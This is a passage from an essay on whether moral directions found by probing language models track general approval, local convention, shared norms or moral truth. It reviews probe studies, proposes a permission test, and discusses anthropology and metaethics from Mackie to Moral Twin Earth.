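of their total variation. With k = 6 and c = 0.26 this is 38%, compared with 18% for the non-moral probes. The difference is clear, but the comparison is an easy one. The non-moral probes detected sentiment, register (style), grammaticality, tense, number and topic, and there is no reason why a direction for past tense should resemble one for plural nouns. The moral probes all detected varieties of the same thing. A fairer comparison would use six kinds of non-moral norm, such as etiquette and prudence. Liga and colleagues' results suggest that those probes would share a large component too, and that it might overlap with the moral one.

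Such figures depend strongly on the neutral sentences, as Reblitz-Richardson's own checks show. When he compared six non-moral concepts with the same 40 neutral statements, instead of giving each concept its own matched set, their average similarity rose to 0.53, twice the figure for morality.

In their study of six models using the ETHICS benchmark, Xu and colleagues asked whether morality itself divides into parts. They trained separate probes for the benchmark's sections on duty, consequences, virtue, justice and everyday morality. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the duty probe classified 67% of the virtue cases correctly, while the everyday morality probe classified only 51% of the justice cases correctly, which is about chance. They concluded that the models do not reduce ethics to a single dimension from bad to good.

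The questions differ between sections, so that conclusion doesn't follow. In the virtue section, the task is to judge whether a character trait fits someone's behaviour, so "yes" is the right answer when the trait is "cruel" and the person is cruel. A probe that tracked goodness perfectly would do badly on such items. Later checks by Xu and colleagues weakened the conclusion further. They found that the probes relied partly on surface wording, and that adding the probe directions to a model's activations changed whether it preferred option A or B without making its answers more accurate.

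| Study | What it compares | Main result | What could explain it without a separate moral verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liga and colleagues | Better and worse acts under five standards | The same heads and nearly the same direction serve all five | – |
| Yu and colleagues | Moral violations and breaches of social norms | A modest separation for each moral concern | The kind or seriousness of the violation |
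| Reblitz-Richardson | Moral and neutral sentences | Moral probes share a component | Emotion, or norms in general |
| Xu and colleagues | Labels from five ethical frameworks | Probes often fail on another framework | Different questions and wording |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from these differences in controls. Only Liga and colleagues varied the standard and the verdict independently, so their study is the best evidence on whether moral verdicts have their own direction. Their results suggest that moral verdicts largely do not. The other studies suggest that models represent moral subject matter, which Liga and colleagues also found.

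### Manners and dangers in cultural comparisons

If a moral direction carries general evaluation, its scores should follow whichever standard the text applies. Drinking tap water is sensible in some countries and risky in others, and nobody thinks the difference is moral. A direction for approval in general could still score "drinking tap water in [Country]" higher for Norway than for a country with unsafe water. More generally, we can write the change in a score between two societies as

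Δscore = aΔM + bΔE + cΔP

where M, E and P are how good the act is by the standards of morality, etiquette and prudence, and a, b and c are the weights of those standards in the direction. For tap water, ΔM and ΔE are zero and ΔP is not, so the score changes although the moral assessment is the same.

The practices in cross-cultural studies are rarely this clear-cut. Some people consider gambling a sin, while others consider it a bad financial decision, and offering a bribe is riskier where the police enforce the law. If a model's score for gambling varies between countries, the score may be tracking warnings about debt rather than moral disapproval. Many of Eriksson and colleagues' scenarios were about manners, so errors on them are weak evidence of how models represent moral differences.

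If the direction covers norms of all sorts, variation of this kind would support the view that it follows local convention, but would not show that a specifically moral representation does. Such a direction could also hide moral differences between societies. If a society considers divorce morally acceptable but financially ruinous, its warnings about money could offset its moral tolerance, giving divorce the same score as in a morally stricter society.

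Researchers could address this by asking people in each country to rate every practice separately for morality, manners and prudence, as Liga and colleagues' annotators did for their phrases. If differences in the direction's scores still followed the moral ratings after controlling for the other two, the direction would be tracking moral opinion in particular. The phrases about tents and hedges would also give a quick test of MoralDirection. Its templates mix politeness with permission and advice, so it may well separate the better phrases from the worse ones under every standard.

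### Putting Turiel's question to a probe

Turiel's question could provide a more direct test. The four studies sort their material by kind of norm, but none of them varies whether the act is allowed. A researcher could score each act alone and again with the words "in a country where this is allowed", and call the difference δ. If the direction treats moral rules as independent of authority, permission should raise the scores of breaches of convention much more than those of moral offences:

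T = average δ(conventional) − average δ(moral)

The example below uses invented scores.

| Act | Alone | Where it is allowed | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a colleague's lunch | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Wearing a swimsuit to a funeral | −0.5 | 0.0 | +0.5 |

In this example, T is 0.4. As in the proposed test of historical practices, the subtraction cancels any fixed effect of the added words, and the two acts need similar starting scores. This is because a murder at −1 and a breach of table manners at −0.2 would differ in seriousness as well as in the kind of norm they break. The researcher should also write new examples, because the models' training data probably includes discussions of Turiel's schoolyard examples.

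A value of T near zero would be ambiguous. If permission raised the scores of both moral and conventional acts a lot, the direction would be tracking whatever rule the prompt stated. If permission raised neither score, the model might have failed to process the added words, as small models often do with "not". A second probe, trained to tell permitted acts from forbidden ones, could check whether the model represented the permission. Reversing the test would also help, by placing harmless acts, such as whistling, in a country that forbids them.

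Even a clearly positive T would need a human comparison, because people differ over what counts as convention. If the model's scores rated cleaning a toilet with a flag, one of Haidt and colleagues' stories, as acceptable once it was permitted, they would resemble the judgments of students at elite universities; otherwise they would be closer to those of most other participants. The test should also include harms to adults, such as whipping a sailor, since people seem to make more allowance for local practice there than for hitting a classmate.

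The test could also show whether a model uses its information about the standard for more than labeling the subject. A researcher could remove the direction associated with words for morality, as Liga and colleagues did, and measure T again. If permission then excused taking a colleague's lunch as readily as wearing a swimsuit to a funeral in the model's answers, the direction would have been helping the model treat moral rules as independent of authority.

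## Would a direction that never varied be tracking what is right?

A direction that never varied would not necessarily be tracking what is right. Societies can agree because they share an error, or because evolution gave people everywhere similar feelings. Variation is no easier to interpret, because one correct principle can give different verdicts in different circumstances. Philosophers have debated for centuries whether agreement in human opinion, though not in models, is evidence of moral truth and whether disagreement is evidence against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) cites the ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus, who concluded from people's disagreements that nothing is good or bad by nature.

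### Seven rules in 60 societies

Most of the evidence for shared norms comes from anthropology. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of living together. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property.

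The researchers used an archive of ethnographies covering a random sample of 60 societies from six regions. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, and a trained ethnographer had lived in each one for more than a year. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and recorded whether people considered each behaviour good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, went through the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three then discussed and settled their disagreements.

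This produced 962 observations, and in 961 of them people approved of the behaviour. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who admired open theft as a show of dominance. However, seven other paragraphs about them report that they valued respect for property.

How much can we conclude from finding no society that condemned any of the seven? If a share p of all societies condemned a behaviour, the probability that n randomly chosen societies would include none of them is

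(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that the sample leaves reasonably possible.

| Behaviour | Societies with recorded approval | Largest share that could condemn it |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 5% |
| Helping kin | 47 | 6% |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 7% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 7% |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 | 8% |
| Being brave | 32 | 9% |
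| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 28% |

The evidence is good for property and kin but thin for fair division. The coding was also generous, since the mere mention of "property rights" counted as approval. The coders' initial agreement was only moderate, and poor for fair division. But they disagreed only about whether a paragraph showed approval at all, and one coder never saw condemnation where another saw approval. The absence of counterexamples is therefore more reliable than the exact counts.

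In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that the list omits hitting people, which he expects to be wrong in any community. He also asks why people regard cooperation as a duty instead of simply liking it, as they like ice cream.

### How everyone can be wrong

Respect for property was the most widespread of the seven rules, and it best shows how a shared norm can contain an error. Curry and colleagues recorded only whether a society had the rule, but they note that societies differed in who could own what, and that some allowed people to own other people. There, the rule protected slaveholders, and helping someone escape could count as theft. A direction that tracked the shared rule perfectly would not reveal this error.

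Slavery had wide approval for much of history. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, cites Aristotle, who thought that people could justly acquire slaves through war, and the Book of Exodus, which spares a master from punishment if the slave he has beaten gets up after a day or two. Every country has since outlawed slavery, most of them in the past two centuries. If wide agreement proved a moral view correct, slavery would have been permissible in 1700 and would be wrong today.

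Agreement can still be evidence, but its strength depends on whether the societies reached their views independently. Suppose that a moral question has two possible answers, that both seem equally likely at the start, and that each society has a 60% chance of getting it right. If ten societies agree and each reached its view independently, the odds that they are right are

(0.6 / 0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

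If a single cause produced all ten views, the odds are only 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, so ten societies provide no more evidence than one.

Evolution is an obvious candidate for a single cause. Parents who favoured their own children left more descendants, whether or not favouring one's own children is right. Curry and colleagues explain the seven rules by natural selection and culture. Enoch (2008) surveys arguments about moral disagreement in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* and mentions the philosopher Sharon Street's view that evolution explains much basic moral agreement better than objective moral truth does. If a norm would have spread whether or not it was correct, its spread is no evidence that it is correct, though its evolutionary origin doesn't make it false.

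Some people who believe in moral truth think that certain shared norms are mistaken. Curry and colleagues counted favouring one's family or group as a form of cooperation that people approve of. Huemer thinks that the belief that one's own group matters more is a bias instilled by culture, and that evolution probably produced the belief that one's own children matter more. If he is right, a direction that tracked shared norms would be equally wrong about outsiders in every language.

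### Mackie's argument from relativity

The opposite inference runs from variation to convention. The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave it its best-known form in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). His target was moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true whatever anyone thinks of them. Following Enoch's reconstruction, we can set out the argument in three steps:

1. Moral opinions differ deeply between cultures and periods.
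2. The best explanation is that these opinions reflect ways of life, not an objective moral reality that some people perceive better than others.
3. Moral opinions therefore probably reflect ways of life.

Mackie used monogamy as an example, writing that "people approve of monogamy because they participate in a monogamous way of life", and not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* adds that he was struck by how hard moral disagreements are to resolve.

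The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so a better explanation would defeat it. A cruder version is meant as a proof: the ancient Greeks accepted slavery and we reject it, so there is no truth about whether slavery is wrong. Enoch replies that the Greeks may have been mistaken. To rule this out, this version would have to assume that neither side was mistaken, which no realist has reason to accept.

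One realist reply is that some apparent disagreements come from applying the same principle in different circumstances, and Enoch mentions the treatment of the elderly as an example. Suppose two communities both accept the rule "choose whatever leads to the fewest deaths", and each includes an old man who can no longer walk. One is a travelling band of 12, including him, that must reach its winter camp before the food runs out. If the others carry him, there is a 30% chance that all 12 will starve. The other is a village with plenty of stored grain.

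| Community | Expected deaths if they look after him | Expected deaths if they leave him | Verdict on leaving him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling band | 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 | 1 | Permissible |
| Village | 0 | 1 | Wrong |

"Leaving an old man behind" should get different scores in these communities even though they share the same principle. To test whether circumstances explain the difference, a researcher could add them to the phrase, as in "leaving behind an old man when carrying him could starve the whole band". If the two communities' scores then agree, the difference came from their circumstances, and if the scores still differ, it probably comes from their norms.

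Differences in factual belief can also explain some moral disagreement. People who disagree about how to treat a corpse may really disagree about what happens after death. But Enoch doubts that facts and circumstances explain all moral disagreement. He thinks it very unlikely that teaching a Nazi about pain and humiliation would have made him support human rights.

Enoch explains the remaining disagreement mainly by self-interest. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that people should give nearly all their money to famine relief. Even if they are right, self-interest would explain why almost nobody agrees, since agreeing would mean giving up one's possessions or admitting to being a terrible person. It can also explain why people disagree more about ethics than about mathematics, where they rarely have much at stake in the answer. Enoch adds that it would be surprising if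 the American South had opposed slavery while the North defended it. He doesn't offer this as proof of moral realism, since people who deny moral truth can accept the same explanation.

David Brink, another realist, argued in 1989 that many moral disputes depend on complicated non-moral facts, so realists need not expect complete agreement (reported in Cofnas, 2019, *A debunking explanation for moral progress*).

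These replies seem to me to defend realism successfully, but they are a problem for anyone who thinks a language model has learned moral truth.

If self-interest distorted what slaveholders wrote, a model trained on their writing would learn the distortion too. The more disagreement realists attribute to bias, the less they can trust the text as testimony about what is right. So if a direction's scores vary even when the circumstances are the same, that variation is evidence that the direction doesn't track moral correctness, even if there is a moral truth to track.

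### Moral Twin Earth

Researchers usually decide what a direction is about by finding out what makes its score rise and fall. A thought experiment about moral words suggests that this method may not be enough. The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used it in 1991 to object to naturalist moral realism, the view that moral facts are objective facts about the natural world.

They adapted an example from Hilary Putnam, who imagined a distant planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. People there use the word "water" for their own liquid, so they don't contradict us if they say "water is not H₂O". This suggests that "water" refers to whatever substance has regulated people's use of the word. Some naturalists, such as Richard Boyd, have proposed a similar account of moral words.

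*Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains the objection with the example of happiness. Suppose that our praise and blame depend on whether an action maximises happiness. On the naturalist's account, "right" then refers to maximising happiness. In a second society much like ours, the use of "right" depends on some other property, such as conformity to certain duties. A doctor is considering a lie that would spare a patient needless grief. We call the lie right, and they say it is not. On the naturalist's account both statements can be true, because the two societies are talking about different properties. But they seem to disagree about whether the doctor may lie. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the account is wrong about moral words.

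The same difficulty could arise with two models. One model's scores might rise with the happiness an act produces, and another's with conformity to duty. If a direction represents whatever its scores vary with, these two directions represent different things and can't conflict, even when the models give opposite advice about the same lie. On the same assumption, a direction that always matched slaveholders' norms would be accurate about those norms, and nobody could call it a mistaken representation of right and wrong.

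A thermometer's reading rises with the air temperature and also when the sun shines on it. We say that it reads too high in the sun because people use it to measure the air. For a moral direction, the missing evidence would similarly be how the model uses it, for instance in giving advice. The comparison with words is imperfect, though, because no community uses a direction to argue about what to do.

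Realists have several replies. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the example stops being convincing once someone fills in the details. It also suggests that the two societies may disagree about what to do, even if each speaks truly about its own property. If the same holds for models, researchers could still identify a direction by what moves its score, and look for the disagreement in the models' advice. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* notes that the objection targets causal theories of how moral words refer, so a realist could adopt a different theory. Enoch thinks that every realist must explain how moral words refer, but that this is a general problem with little connection to disagreement.

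Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, defend the intuition that the two societies disagree, responding to an attempt to explain it away. In 2025 Timothy Williamson suggested that groups who draw different distinctions can still disagree about whose distinction is more natural, as scientists might. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts much of this but questions whether the comparison with science extends to conclusions about what we should do.

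### Is moral change evidence of moral truth?

Moral opinion varies over time as well as between places, and Huemer argues that the direction of change over time supports realism. He describes a long trend towards liberalism, meaning recognising people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless violence. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a real democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Governments have also abolished slavery, given women the vote and largely given up torture as a method of investigation.

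Huemer argues that biological evolution is too slow to explain these changes. He says cultural explanations can account for each change separately, but make their shared direction look like a coincidence. He proposes instead that liberalism is correct and that people have some ability to recognise moral truths. In his account, a few people in each generation recognise slightly more of these truths than their contemporaries, and their views gradually spread. John Locke, for example, defended tolerance of other religions but not of atheists, and later reformers could build on his position.

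Huemer argues that if moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and people tend to abolish what they consider seriously unjust, then the injustice of slavery made its abolition predictable. On his account, the injustice does not physically cause anything. He compares this with mathematics, where people can know truths that have no causal powers.

Cofnas explains the same trend without appealing to moral truth. Most people dislike being bullied or exploited, so they demand better treatment when they have the power to get it. He cites anthropological evidence that nomadic hunter-gatherers prevented any man from dominating the others. Hierarchies returned with farming, and large states made resistance harder, so the liberal trend is partly a return to an older arrangement. Peace and prosperity also make people more sensitive to violence and more likely to empathise with others. Cofnas argues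 that natural selection explains empathy, so moral beliefs based on empathy need not reflect moral truth.

His account fits the uneven spread of liberal values. People have extended equality much further within their own societies than to foreigners. The United States spends less than 1% of its federal budget on foreign aid, and in a 2017 survey 57% of likely voters thought this was too much, while 6% thought it was too little. Growing concern for animals is harder to explain by self-interest, since animals can't campaign for themselves, but empathy could explain it. Huemer could reply that moral progress is unfinished and that bias in favour of one's own group is especially hard to overcome.

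*Testing Moral Progress* argues that rising wealth explains the changes in values better than moral learning does, and questions whether opinions have converged or only changed. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that views can converge for reasons unrelated to their truth, so a moral realist needs separate evidence that they converged for the right reasons.

The coincidence Huemer points to is also less surprising than it looks, because opposition to slavery and opposition to racism were closely connected, campaigners borrowed one another's arguments, and countries copied or pressured each other. So these changes are not independent evidence, just as the ten societies with a common cause were not. Cofnas seems right that convergence by itself supports neither side.

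### How results should change the probabilities

A result favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. In symbols, for two candidates A and B and a result E,

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

The experiment contributes the last fraction, the likelihood ratio. Suppose researchers found clear scores on contested items that stayed the same across languages, named societies and training texts from different centuries. All the numbers in the following example are invented. The last column adds the finding that the scores also stay the same when neutral words replace pleasant and unpleasant ones. In the example, this added finding is ten times less likely than not if the direction tracks word pleasantness, and certain otherwise.

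| Candidate | Probability beforehand | Probability of stable, clear scores | Probability afterwards | With neutral wording as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word pleasantness | 30% | 0.40 | 82% | 31% |
| Local convention | 30% | 0.01 | 2% | 8% |
| Dominant convention | 20% | 0.05 | 7% | 26% |
| Shared norms | 19% | 0.05 | 6% | 25% |
| Moral correctness | 1% | 0.40 | 3% | 10% |

Stable scores alone nearly triple the probability that the direction tracks moral correctness, but they also nearly triple the probability that it tracks word pleasantness, which started much higher. Neutral wording cuts the figure for pleasantness from 0.40 to 0.04, which makes every other candidate more probable. Moral correctness rises to 10%, ten times its starting probability, but is still unlikely. A convinced moral realist would start with a higher probability and therefore end with a higher one.

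Scores on contested items that follow each society's opinion would support local convention only if they still do so when the phrase states the circumstances. If stating the circumstances removes the differences between societies, that would favour dominant convention, shared norms and moral correctness over local convention. Scores near zero on contested items would favour shared norms, and scores that changed only with the majority view in the training text would favour a dominant convention.

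A historical model would seem to show moral knowledge most clearly if it classified slavery, described in neutral words, as wrong after training on text that mostly defended it. This result would be strong evidence against both kinds of convention, but it would not show that the model had found a moral truth. Huemer could say that the model had overcome the biases of its period, as reformers did. But it might only have applied the period's own rules more consistently than its writers did, for example by extending the rule against taking children from their parents to the children of slaves. That consistency could produce the result whether or not there are moral truths.
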